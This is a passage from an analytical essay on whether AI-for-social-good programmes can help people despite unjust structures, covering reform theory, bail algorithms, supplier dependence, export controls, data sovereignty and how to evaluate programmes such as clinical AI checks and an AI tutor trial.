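*Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* argues against the claim and points out that Wertheimer himself rejected it. The paper's subtitle, "Allowing the Wrong, to Do More Good", suggests why rejecting the claim doesn't settle what governments should do. A regulator could decide that a company's terms are wrong and still let the programme run, because a ban would leave patients with nothing. Making the company change its terms would be better, provided that the company wouldn't leave as a result. The regulator would need to know how likely the company was to leave, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate that risk.

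### The patient who cannot wait

The defender's most powerful argument concerns a particular person, such as a woman with TB who lives a long way from any radiologist. Software can flag her X-ray this afternoon, a laboratory can confirm the disease, and six months of antibiotics will probably cure her. In a just economy she would have had a doctor, but that economy won't arrive before she dies or infects her children. Anyone who withholds the software until its maker treats people better adds to the harm injustice has already done her, because of wrongs she had no part in.

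The critic responds by asking who left the woman to choose between software and no care. Governments, lenders, donors and companies made decisions that determined how many doctors her district has, and some of them may now be offering her the tool. Kuyumcuoğlu, in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, notes that Wertheimer's market test leaves out how well off the two sides are apart from the deal, and that Sample finds the test conservative. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a traveller whose hotel room has been burgled needs cash at once and has only her phone left to sell. With more time she could get as much as $1,000 for it, but she can find only one buyer and has to accept much less. The theft makes the low price look unfair even though the buyer isn't the thief, and the market test can miss this. In the critic's view, a tool that seems generous compared with no care may seem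 much less generous compared with the care the woman should have had.

The defender can accept all of this and reply that the traveller will be no better off if the only buyer walks away. Knowing who created a bad set of options helps us decide whom to blame and who should pay to improve them, but it doesn't give a nurse treating a patient a reason to leave the machine off. Anyone who wants to refuse the tool as a protest should also explain why the patient ought to bear the resulting harm, and whether the patient agreed to bear it.

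This reply works for the nurse, but it is weaker for people who can change the options. A health minister with a five-year budget can train radiographers, negotiate better terms or buy something else. Instead of software, the minister could also fund food rations like those that prevented TB in Jharkhand, which would take much less time than building a just economy.

A patient's urgent need also justifies using a tool only if the tool helps. The case is good for X-ray software that leads to a confirmed diagnosis and a course of antibiotics, even though no trial has yet shown that such screening reduces deaths. The case is weaker for AI advice to clinicians, because the trial in Nairobi was inconclusive.

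### Reforms that shift power

The Austrian-French theorist André Gorz offered a way to judge help given within an unjust system. In *A Strategy for Labor*, published in French in 1964, he distinguished reformist reforms, which are limited to what is practicable within the existing system, from non-reformist reforms, which start from what people need and try to make that possible.

Engler and Engler (2021), in *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution*, identify several themes in Gorz's standards for non-reformist reforms, though they say the standards were not always precise. Such a reform is a step towards something larger. It leaves ordinary people with more power and elites with less, which makes the next reform easier to win. How people get the reform also matters. Workers who win a raise of a dollar an hour through a hard strike learn what they can do together, which they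 would not learn if their employer simply granted the raise.

Critics of AI for social good sometimes borrow this distinction, but it doesn't support the impossibility claim. Gorz was arguing against communists who rejected improvements in workers' lives for fear of making capitalism more bearable, an attitude he called "fossilized thinking". He accepted that the system could absorb almost any reform and empty it of content. But he thought movements had to take that risk, because refusing every compromise would leave them isolated and no closer to power.

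The computer scientist Ben Green applied the distinction to this field in *"Good" Isn't Good Enough* (2019), a paper for a workshop on AI for social good. He argues that computer scientists lack a theory of what good is and of how societies change. He writes that they behave like a "greedy algorithm", a program that always takes the best immediate step. A walker in fog who only goes uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if a mountain stands beyond the next valley. Green thinks a field that only improves existing systems will likewise miss much better arrangements.

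The comparison has a weakness because the walker gets stuck by following a rule against going downhill, and societies have no such rule. A city can use software to shorten the queue for housing this year and build more houses the next. Green therefore needs to show that the small improvement makes the large one less likely, perhaps because it uses up money or calms public anger that might have led to something better.

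Green's best example is American bail, which he discusses in *Data Science as Political Action* (2018, later updated). Many courts make defendants pay to stay out of jail until their trial, so poor people wait in cells while richer ones go home. Data scientists, senators and others proposed replacing money with algorithms that predict who will miss court or be arrested again. Green objects that this would change how judges choose whom to jail before trial but keep pretrial detention itself. Campaigners instead wanted to end cash bail and most or all pretrial detention. That was a realistic demand, since a 2018 survey found 46% of American voters in favour of ending cash bail and 24% against. In the same year, more than 100 advocacy groups asked for reform without the algorithms, and in 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted them, withdrew its support.

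These two reforms compete, because a legislature that rewrites its bail law will probably not do so again for years. Green also argues that the algorithms might do harm, partly by letting officials take credit for reform while they ignore larger changes. But he doesn't show that any state would have ended pretrial detention without them. In some states the algorithms might even have helped, by reassuring legislators who were afraid to abolish cash bail without a replacement.

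Green says reformist reforms can have value in the right conditions, and he doesn't conclude that data science is useless. He asks data scientists to compare their tools with other reforms and not only with the present situation. Green's later book, *Algorithmic Realism*, offers them a practical guide to working for social justice. LPE Project's *Algorithmic Imaginaries* likewise calls the choice between gradual reform and structural change a false one, and cites the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's idea that a distant ideal needs "accessible waystations".

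### One program, two kinds of reform

Gorz thought the same proposal could be either kind of reform. A plan to build 500,000 homes might enrich private landowners and builders, or it might take over their land and make construction a public service. Hans de Zwart suggested that Amsterdam use an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied, and this too could be either kind of reform.

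Suppose a record-matching program finds 6,000 households in a city that are each missing €600 a year, and the city pays them all, at a cost of €3.6 million. In one version, the welfare office runs the program as it likes. The mayor presents the payments as proof that the system works, and nobody asks why so many people had missed out. Two years later the budget is tight, and the office uses the same matched records to look for overpayments.

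In the other version, welfare recipients have campaigned for the program and won conditions. A local law makes the payments automatic and bans any use of the records for investigations. The city must also publish why people had not claimed. The published figures show that 4,000 of the 6,000 households had given up on the same long form, and the campaigners use this evidence to get the form abolished for everyone.

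In both versions, the families receive the same money in the first year. The code, training data, cloud supplier and any data labellers are also the same, so the technology's origins can't explain why the second version is better.

Later events could reverse the judgement on either version. In the second version, a new council might repeal the law, or the campaigners might take jobs in the welfare office and stop organising. Engler and Engler describe this danger in many movements that helped to administer the reforms they had won. In the first version, if the mayor tries to cut the payments, 6,000 families who have grown used to them might organise for the first time. A city therefore can't settle the question at the launch, and would have to check again after a few years what recipients can refuse or demand.

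### Which versions survive

The inheritance premise fails, and so does the claim that nothing built on unjust structures can do real good. The three causal versions of the charge can still be made against particular programmes, but each needs different facts to support it.

To show that a programme's benefit depends on injustice, a critic needs its accounts. These should show what the programme would cost if it paid workers decently and did not secretly sell data, and whether its funders could afford that. For many small projects the extra cost is probably modest, and if so, critics should demand that the funders pay it.

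To show that a programme strengthens those responsible for injustice, a critic needs evidence that the supplier gained money, data, contracts or influence over the law that it would not have gained without the programme. The critic must also show that the supplier used this gain to do harm, and that the harm was large compared with the benefit. The charge is most plausible where a whole government comes to rely on one company, and least plausible for a clinic that could change its supplier in a week.

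Blocking is the hardest charge to prove, but it could be the most serious, because the better remedy might have helped far more people. The critic has to identify a remedy that had a budget or enough votes, and show that it lost them because of the AI programme. For bail, a state legislature's records might contain that evidence. For TB screening, a critic could look in a health ministry's budget for money that officials moved from food or staff to software, and then estimate how many more people would have stayed well if officials hadn't moved it.

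## Control by suppliers, governments and communities

A clinic that has just started a free trial of an AI tool can usually switch suppliers in a week, but a few years later switching may be very hard. Suppose a company lets a district's clinics use a tool that checks nurses' notes, free for two years. The clinics reorganize their patient records to suit it, and the nursing college trains students to work with its warnings. The health ministry stops updating its printed guidelines and cuts the two posts for doctors who answered nurses' questions by phone. Each step saves money. When the free period ends, the company can raise the price, change what it does with the records or drop the product, and the district would need a year or more to rebuild what it gave up.

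All of this could happen without the company planning it, and price may be the smallest part of the risk. In the Nairobi trial, the model's fees were about 4 cents a patient. A clinic with 25,000 visits a year, roughly the average at Penda, would pay $1,000 a year, or $10,000 if the price rose tenfold. A ministry could budget for the increase, but rebuilding the doctors' experience would take longer.

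### A thousand clinics

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a scheme to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) puts the partners' joint commitment at $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, while GeekWire describes it as "up to" $50 million. That is at most $50,000 a clinic, and the announcement does not separate cash from free technology. The tools are meant to help staff with tasks such as registering patients, deciding who needs care most urgently and making referrals. The scheme begins in Rwanda. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, reported that it would cover several countries, but the partners' announcement named only Rwanda.

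The announcement also omits who will hold patients' data, what clinics will pay after 2028 and how a country could leave. Private contracts may cover all of this, but patients and nurses can't check them. Progress is also hard to judge. Six months after the launch, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described the 1,000 clinics as a plan that would start with a Rwandan pilot, and did not report how many clinics were already using the tools.

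Bill Gates warned that health inequality would deepen if Africa received AI only after richer countries had benefited, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). In September his foundation promised at least $1 billion for AI over two years, with 40% each for health and education and 10% each for farming and for underlying resources such as language data. In an accompanying report, the foundation calls for countries and communities to decide how their data is managed, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). That is a good standard for judging Horizon 1000, but the program's terms have not been published. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*, observed that the foundation puts less emphasis on paying for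 safeguards than on widening access.

Rwanda is in a better position to bargain than many countries. Since April 2025 it has run its own National Health Intelligence Centre, which analyses health data as they come in. *Bill Gates Visits Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre* (allAfrica, 2026) describes his tour of it. The foundation also does not rely on a single AI company. *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA per salvare la salute* (Rinaldi, 2026) mentions a $200 million partnership with Anthropic, a few months after the one with OpenAI. But a clinic benefits from the foundation's choice of suppliers only if the clinic's own tool can run on more than one company's model.

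### The withdrawal of June 2026

A government may also stop a supplier from keeping its promises. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

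Export controls normally apply to goods and technical information that leave a country. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used a letter that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without public consultation. Officials said a tester had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only minor weaknesses, which other public models could also reveal. The government may have had a sound reason to act, but a clinic that relied on the model would still have lost access to it.

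The controls ended on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The department had already allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations, Tech Policy Press reported. A health ministry in Kigali has no say in defining US interests, but the commerce secretary said that officials had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with them (Bove, 2026).

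None of these accounts identifies an aid programme that lost a service. Fortune (2026) quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, as saying that British hospitals had lost access to Fable 5. But the model had been public for only three days, and few hospitals can have come to depend on it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) noted that Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. The order would not have covered Penda's tool, which uses an OpenAI model.

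The episode therefore shows a risk to aid programmes, but not that any was harmed. According to the Atlantic Council, African governments learned of the order from the news three days later. The council compares the order with the continent's reliance on foreign telecommunications, cloud computing and digital identity systems. If Commerce had issued the same order two years after clinics had built a model into their routines, nurses might have lost access to it without warning.

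Governments still can't plan for the next order with much confidence. In August the Trump administration completed a framework for testing the most powerful models before release, but it has not published the text. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what this leaves unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

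### Models a clinic can keep

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, so anyone with enough computing power can download them and run a private copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers then lose control of the model. People who worry about misuse see this as a danger, but it protects a health ministry, because nobody abroad can switch off its copy. The ministry can also test one version and keep it, while a company may alter a model that it runs on its own servers. American open-weight models are exempt from the new testing framework too, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*.

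Open weights reduce dependence on the model's developer, but the ministry still needs chips, electricity and engineers. If it rents servers from an American cloud company, it has replaced one foreign supplier with another. If it buys its own, it needs advanced chips, and the US government already limits which countries can buy them. The developer might also stop publishing new versions, leaving the clinics with an ageing model whose mistakes nobody else is correcting.

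Whether a country can afford to run its own model depends largely on scale. If servers, power and engineers cost a ministry $400,000 a year, the same money would pay a commercial model's fees for 10 million visits at 4 cents each, the number that 400 clinics of Penda's average size handle in a year. Running its own model would waste a single clinic's money, but might save some for a country with 1,000 such clinics. A cheaper precaution is to use a foreign company's model while keeping a weaker local one and the printed guidelines ready for use. A ministry can also ask for a fixed notice period, a limit on price rises and a full copy of its records in a format that other software can read. It is most likely to get these terms if it asks before signing.

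### When the state is the supplier

India's Aadhaar is a reason not to assume that public ownership would solve the problems caused by foreign companies. Aadhaar is a government identity system that gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints and eye scans, and more than a billion people have one. Its supporters wanted food and money to reach the right person, and they wanted to stop dealers from claiming rations for people who did not exist.

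The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested this in a large randomised trial in Jharkhand, where the state made recipients in some areas prove their identity through Aadhaar to collect subsidised food. The requirement alone did not reduce theft. It made collecting food slightly more costly for the average household, and people who had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less. The state later used the transaction records to cut supplies to shops that should have had grain left over. Theft then fell sharply, but recipients also got less food.

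In the worst individual case, Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old in Jharkhand, died in 2017 after officials cancelled her family's ration card, which was not linked to Aadhaar. Her mother and food rights campaigners said she starved, while officials blamed malaria. The trial is better evidence of how the system worked in general, and it shows losses among people entitled to help.

Critics also fear surveillance, since one Aadhaar number can connect records that used to be separate. In 2020 the journalist Kumar Sambhav Shrivastava published government documents in *HuffPost India* about a planned social registry that would update itself when people moved city, changed jobs, bought property or married. In 2018 Rachna Khaira, a reporter at *The Tribune*, had paid an anonymous seller 500 rupees for a login that displayed the names, addresses and phone numbers of Aadhaar holders. The agency in charge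 said that fingerprints and eye scans were safe, and filed a police complaint that named her. These reports document a plan to track people and a serious leak, but they don't establish that officials routinely used Aadhaar to follow particular citizens, though citizens would have little chance of finding out if they had.

In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare but struck down a provision that let private companies demand it. Later rules reopened some private uses. An independent court can therefore limit a state system, but a government can later loosen those limits. Families that need rations can't look for another state the way a ministry can look for another AI company.

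### Giving the affected people a say

Bondi and colleagues want those families to have power over a project from the beginning. They set out their method as questions for researchers to keep asking. In practice it would go roughly like this:

1. Researchers find partners, often through charities, and bring at least one member of every affected group onto the project or an advisory panel. They add any group they later find they have missed.
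2. Everyone agrees on the likely timescale, benefits and risks, and on how the partnership could end. Community representatives have the power to end it.
3. The researchers compensate participants, in money or another way, and credit those who shape the work, if appropriate as co-authors.
4. Participants say what they want to be able to do or be, with priority for the most vulnerable. They look for abilities that make others possible, as reading helps people to find work.
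5. The group checks whether the project fits these wishes. If a community accepts elephant hunting and the researchers want to prevent it, they may have to stop.
6. The researchers introduce the system in stages. The community judges what it has done to people's abilities, including any it has reduced.

Some of the authors tried the first step in Mumbai, at two workshops on TB with health officials, charities and companies. The participants identified needs that AI researchers would not have considered on their own. This supports the case for asking, although a workshop of officials and experts is very different from a panel of patients.

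Bondi and colleagues reject simple voting because a majority might approve a polluting factory beside a river even though it would harm the people living there. They prefer guided discussion aimed at decisions everyone can reasonably accept, and cite vTaiwan, a programme that uses an online platform to find shared positions on new laws. They also mention a food charity for which researchers collected people's preferences and built a "virtual democracy", in which simulated voters decide where donations go. This reduces the need for meetings, but it turns participation into another prediction problem, and simulated voters can't object to how the charity frames the question.

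They admit that their approach takes much more time and money than most AI research. An experiment for a paper may take a week, while a field trial can take months or years and earn a young researcher little credit. They therefore ask universities and conferences to reward such work.

### Decolonial proposals and the question of power

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, start from "coloniality", the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. A country may have its own flag and parliament while people elsewhere still decide which knowledge counts and who profits. They describe technology companies as "metropoles", or centres of power, with users and civil society at the edge. They recommend three kinds of change:

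- AI researchers should examine the assumptions and interests behind their own technical work, through what the paper calls a critical technical practice.
- Knowledge should travel in both directions, so that researchers also learn from the communities they used to instruct. The paper's term is "reverse tutelage".
- Researchers should build political and emotional ties with affected people, which Bondi and colleagues summarise as a move from benevolence to solidarity.

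Mohamed and colleagues warn against dividing the world into the West and the rest, or presuming to speak for the oppressed. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, so a large company can employ critics of the industry's power. Their proposals work best as advice on noticing problems, but a researcher could follow them sincerely and still work for a company that keeps every decision for itself.

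Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher at Stanford, argued in *Nature* in 2020 that people should ask how AI shifts power rather than whether it is good or fair. An investigator can check this by listing who could refuse, inspect, appeal or profit before a system was introduced, and who can do so afterwards. Kalluri suggests building tools for the people whose data a system uses, for example to audit its decisions or demand corrections. By that measure, a tool that lets a welfare claimant see and contest a score is better than one that gives the official a more accurate score.

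Participation of this kind may change nothing. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy adviser, arranged forms of citizen participation on a ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and classed consultation without power as tokenism. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" and noted that AI already depends on people who contribute without recognition or pay, such as web users who label pictures to prove that they are human. A villager who spends three afternoons improving a company's product has done unpaid work. If the company then ignores her objections but prints her photograph in its annual report, it has also used her for publicity.

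Amsterdam's Participation Council had some real influence over which variables Smart Check used, but it could not stop the project. Bondi and colleagues answer most of this objection by requiring compensation and a power to end the work. But that power becomes less useful as clinics come to depend on the project. If the clinics have already lost their guidelines and telephone doctors, a vote by patients' representatives to end the contract would leave them with no support at all. The district has to maintain an alternative for the representatives' vote to mean much.

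### Māori speech data

The Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand had more control than any advisory panel would give them, because their own broadcaster, Te Hiku Media, built the transcription software. It wanted to transcribe its decades of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud, and it gathered some 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. Its first model was about 86% accurate, and a later one reached 92%.

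Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship, gives access only to people who respect Māori values and the limits of the speakers' consent, and who return any benefits to Māori. Te Hiku has turned down foreign companies that wanted the data. Karya's contracts give speakers a share of later sales, while Te Hiku can refuse a sale altogether.

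A licence binds only those who ask for one. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Te Hiku's staff pointed out that the audio included 1,381 hours of te reo, and objected that the company was using indigenous languages without their communities' permission. Te Hiku could bargain with the labelled recordings it had kept private, but it could not stop a foreign company from using te reo in a product.

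Te Hiku also depends on the state and on large companies. Its language project received NZ$13 million over seven years from the New Zealand government in 2019, and it trains its models with Nvidia's chips and software. But Te Hiku controls the data and the finished models, which probably matter most to speakers, and it would still have both if Nvidia stopped supplying it.

### African languages

Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, is a network of researchers and volunteers who develop language technology for Africa. It began in 2019, and within about a year more than 400 people from over 20 countries had taken part, including translators and speakers with no formal training in AI. The network's 2020 paper, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, presented translation results for more than 30 African languages, and people checked the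 results for about a third of them. Masakhane later produced MasakhaNER, a collection of news text used to train software to recognise the names of people, places and organisations. It covered ten languages at first and was soon extended to 20.

These research achievements gave African languages data and tests that large companies had neglected to build, and gave many African researchers their first publication. They don't show how many patients or farmers later got a better service.

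Masakhane generally publishes its work so that others can build on it, and no tribe or company owns it. The labels in MasakhaNER carry a licence that allows free non-commercial use. Openness helps a student in Kampala who can't pay, but a large company is better placed to turn free data into a product. A ban on commercial use is meant to prevent this, but it also hinders small African start-ups. Researchers at the University of Pretoria have therefore helped to develop the Nwulite Obodo licence, under which users in developing countries get easier terms and those in rich countries are asked to share benefits with the community. Like Te Hiku's licence, it needs somebody with the money to enforce it.

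Google has helped to pay for Masakhane, which is awkward for critics who see community control as the opposite of corporate charity. In 2025 its charitable arm gave $3 million to the network's African languages hub, which plans open tools for more than 40 languages. Better open data could also improve Google's own translation and speech products. But there is no public evidence that Google chose the network's languages or suppressed its findings, and the hub has other funders, including the Gates Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre. A better test of Masakhane's independence would be whether it could criticise Google publicly and survive losing Google's money.

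### Who pays and who speaks

Community control is expensive. About 200,000 people speak te reo, so the New Zealand grant comes to roughly NZ$65 a speaker. The Gates Foundation's 10% share for language data and similar groundwork is about $100 million. Split evenly among Africa's roughly 2,000 languages, that would give each one $50,000, less than a twentieth of what Te Hiku received in a single year. Shared methods would reduce the cost of each new language, which is a good argument for networks like Masakhane, but small communities would still have to wait or depend on a company.

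Te Hiku also started with existing tribal institutions and listeners who had trusted the station for decades, advantages that money can't quickly buy. A settlement of recent migrants, or people who share only a diagnosis, may have no body that could hold a licence. Even Te Hiku has the most authority when it speaks for the far north, and it doesn't speak for every Māori community. Masakhane's contributors speak African languages, but they also have the time, internet access and English to join a research network. Their priorities may be quite different from those of a farmer who speaks the same language and can't read.

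Power inside a community can be as unequal as power between a village and a company. In Salta, interviewers asked the "head of family" to consent for the girls in the survey. If a project there had let the same heads of family control the data and choose the questions, it might have satisfied a funder's rule on community ownership, but it would not have helped a girl who needed to keep her medical history from them.

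## How to test whether a programme does good

Knowing whether a community or a foreign company controls a programme is not enough to tell whether it helps people. Anyone who pays for a programme or approves it therefore needs evidence of its effects as well as of who is in charge. Critics and defenders disagree about who should have to produce the evidence of effects and what should happen before it is available.

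In *Predicted benefits, proven harms* (2023), Dan McQuillan puts the burden of proof on AI's supporters. McQuillan, who teaches creative and social computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, wants writers to stop balancing every criticism with a mention of AI's potential for good. He says the benefits are "still speculative, but the harms have been empirically demonstrated". His examples include badly paid data work, the carbon emissions from training models, and software that helps rank patients or prisoners.

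That was a fair description of most language-model tools in June 2023, when hardly anyone had tested one on patients or pupils. It was already too broad for AI as a whole, since the evaluation of Togo's cash payments had appeared the year before. McQuillan's comparison also lumps different programmes together. The American hospital software that overlooked sick Black patients is a good reason to check an X-ray programme for similar faults, but it doesn't show that the X-ray programme has them. McQuillan would reply that the method causes the harm, because AI suits institutions that already treat people harshly and lets them do so on a larger scale. This is persuasive about a welfare office looking for people to cut off, but much less so about a nurse deciding whether to send a sputum sample to a laboratory.

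Defenders answer that people also die because of delay. Melamed and Ladd warn that countries that adopt AI late will miss its opportunities and may suffer its harms anyway, because they will depend on systems built elsewhere. iAfrica, a regional news site, reported that two patients who died during Korom and colleagues' study at Penda might have survived if clinicians had followed the AI's alerts. Two deaths judged in hindsight can't show how many lives the tool would save overall, but they explain why some clinicians don't want to wait for a perfect trial.

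A ministry seldom has to choose between using a tool everywhere and waiting until it knows whether the tool works. Waiting can do harm. If a tool is equally likely to prevent 500 treatment failures a year in one region or to cause 100, a year's delay leads to 200 more failures on average. But if the ministry can train staff in only half its clinics this year, it can draw lots to decide which half goes first. This doesn't delay the rollout, and the clinics that go second provide a comparison.

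### How much proof to ask for

The right standard depends on who suffers from a mistake and how easily they can undo it. A tool that suggests a diagnosis is fairly low-risk to try, because a clinician can ignore the suggestion and the clinic can switch it off. The clinic could reasonably begin with evidence that the advice is usually correct, someone assigned to look for harm, and a date on which it will stop using the tool unless the results justify keeping it. The surgeon Nicholas Okumu told Michigan Public that even approved AI can cause harm, "so oversight has to stay active".

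Even an inexpensive tool can be hard to give up. Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on automated reasoning for a long time may lose their own skills. A clinic that wants to be able to stop using the tool should check now and then that its staff can still work without it.

A system that officials use to decide who gets benefits needs much more proof before it affects anyone. A claimant can't choose another welfare office, and a wrong decision may leave her unable to pay the rent. The office should first run the system on real cases while staff decide as before, and outsiders should compare its errors for each group with the staff's errors. Once the system is in use, anyone who appeals should keep receiving payments until a person has heard the case. The office can't count its mistakes from appeals alone. If it wrongly cuts off 100 families and only 25 appeal, the appeals will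 uncover at most 25 of those errors.

For either kind of system, an evaluator can ask seven questions:

1. Who defined the problem?
2. What would the same money buy without AI?
3. What outcome does someone measure, and who measures it?
4. Who gains and who loses?
5. What do suppliers take, and on what terms?
6. Who can refuse the system or stop it?
7. What remains when the sponsor leaves?

The order of the questions matters because a bad answer to an early one can make the rest pointless. For example, if nobody needed the tool, its accuracy matters little.

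### Who defined the problem

The best evidence is a document from before anyone had chosen AI, such as the minutes of a patients' meeting, together with an example of a plan that the affected people changed. Many projects have no such document because the funder had chosen AI before they applied. *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) examines 35 calls for proposals and grant announcements from 23 funders, worth about $410 million in total. Google's 2018 competition made using AI a selection criterion. A UNICEF fund asked for data science or AI that would "benefit humanity", and suggested mapping schools from satellite images without making clear whom the maps would help. With a few exceptions, funders expected projects to consult communities when it was too late to change the projects' scope. These documents record what funders asked for, and some projects may have done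 better.

*Becoming Good at AI for Good* (2021), written by people who build such systems, describes relying on partner organisations to define good outcomes. This is wiser than leaving the definition to engineers, but a charity's managers may not want what its clients want. Shi and colleagues admit that a partner may care more about having an "AI story" to tell than about the problem. A project can also fake consultation by holding a workshop after the decisions have been made and publishing the photographs. An evaluator should ask when the workshop took place and what changed because of it.

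### What the same money would buy

Shi and colleagues ask whether society gains more from helping a social care provider use data more efficiently or from a grant to hire five more social workers. Answering such a question requires knowing what each option costs. At 4 US cents a visit, for example, Penda's AI checks would cost $4,000 for 100,000 visits.

In Machakos County Public Service Board's *Registered Clinical Officer II* (2026), an advertisement for a permanent post in Kenya, the basic salary is 34,420 to 46,120 shillings a month. Clinical officers' allowances for health service and risk add 27,000 shillings, according to The Standard's *Hospitals crisis drags on as Duale, Clinical Officers clash over pay deal*. Nandi County Public Service Board (2026) offered a one-year contract at an all-in 50,000 shillings, presumably a month. For medicines, The Global Fund's *Pooled Procurement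 Mechanism Reference Pricing* (2025) lists common malaria treatments at $0.21 to $0.49 each. At 130 shillings to the dollar, $4,000 would buy any one of these:

| Purchase | Price | Amount for $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI checks, model fees only | $0.04 a visit | 100,000 visits |
| Permanent clinical officer, before housing and travel allowances | $472–$562 a month | 7 to 8½ months |
| Clinical officer on a one-year contract | $385 a month | about 10 months |
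| Malaria medicine | $0.21–$0.49 a course | 8,200 to 19,000 courses |

If the 103 officers in the Nairobi trial handled all of Penda's 400,000 visits a year, each would see about 3,900 patients. At that rate, $4,000 would pay an extra officer to see between 2,300 and 3,400 people. The trial's best estimate is that AI checks would prevent 500 treatment failures over 100,000 visits. To match that, the officer would have to prevent one failure for every five to seven patients, which is implausible when only about 2% of Penda's patients have one. But the estimate is uncertain, and if the tool prevents no failures, an officer who prevents even one would do more good. The officer would also do far more good in a place where patients now see nobody.

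The model fee is a poor guide to the full cost. If the tool lengthened visits as much as it did in Korom and colleagues' study, 100,000 visits would take an extra 2.7 years of full-time work, which would cost roughly $15,000 to $18,000 at the permanent officer's pay. If visits took no longer, as the later trial suggests, that cost would be close to zero. By the trial's estimate, lower spending on antibiotics would save $15,000, with a plausible range of $4,000 to $25,000. A clinic may not get that saving if its patients buy their own medicines.

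Penda would have little use for the malaria medicine, even though it looks like a bargain. Agweyu and colleagues found that only 59 of more than 9,000 patients were prescribed an antimalarial. Blood sugar tests would be a more relevant purchase, because officers in the trial classed 3,025 patients as at risk of diabetes but left 2,859 of them untested. If each test cost about $1.40 or less, $4,000 would have covered all 2,859.

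A sponsor can rig this comparison by setting the tool against no service, leaving out staff time, or choosing an alternative the clinic doesn't need. An evaluator can prevent this by asking the clinic's staff, before anyone mentions AI, what they would buy with the money. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) advises funders to pay for the staff and infrastructure that make AI usable, and not to favour AI for its novelty.

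### What outcome, and who measures it

Google's trial of its Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone did much of this well. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that the trial enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over, in 48 mathematics classes at 12 government-supported schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly asks pupils questions and seldom gives them solutions. These classes used it in half their lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs that shared a device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The other classes had their usual lessons. All the teachers had attended the same one-day training, so the training can't explain a difference between the groups.

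Oxford MeasurEd, a research consultancy, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Half the questions covered topics from the weeks of the trial, and the rest ranged more widely. The Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). A gain of this size would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

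That estimate adjusts for the pupils' scores before the trial, when the Gemini classes were slightly behind. Without the adjustment, the gain was 0.216, and chance could have explained it. Adjusting is normal practice and usually gives a more precise answer, but the wide interval means the real gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), describes the gain as roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The conversion implies that a typical year of school in poorer countries adds only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, so the figure is large partly because pupils there usually learn so little in a year. The pupils did not cover more than a year of the syllabus in eight weeks.

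Each school in the trial also had a monitor who charged the devices and dealt with technical faults, which few ordinary schools could afford. The trial also cannot separate the effect of Gemini from that of the devices and the structured pair work. A third group of classes, with the same devices and lesson plan but simple practice exercises instead of AI, would have shown what Gemini itself added.

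A company could make its programme look better by writing the test itself, counting messages instead of marks, or leaving out pupils who gave up. Registering the study plan in advance, as Google and Fab AI did, makes such changes easier to detect.

### Who gains and who loses

In Sierra Leone, pupils who started with higher scores gained much more. The estimated benefit rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation in starting score. It was about 0.25 for a pupil who started at the average, 0.45 for one who started a standard deviation above it, and 0.06 for one who started a standard deviation below. By this estimate, pupils who started about 1.3 standard deviations below average gained nothing. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that new educational tools often widen gaps in this way, and say they want to help the weakest pupils most.

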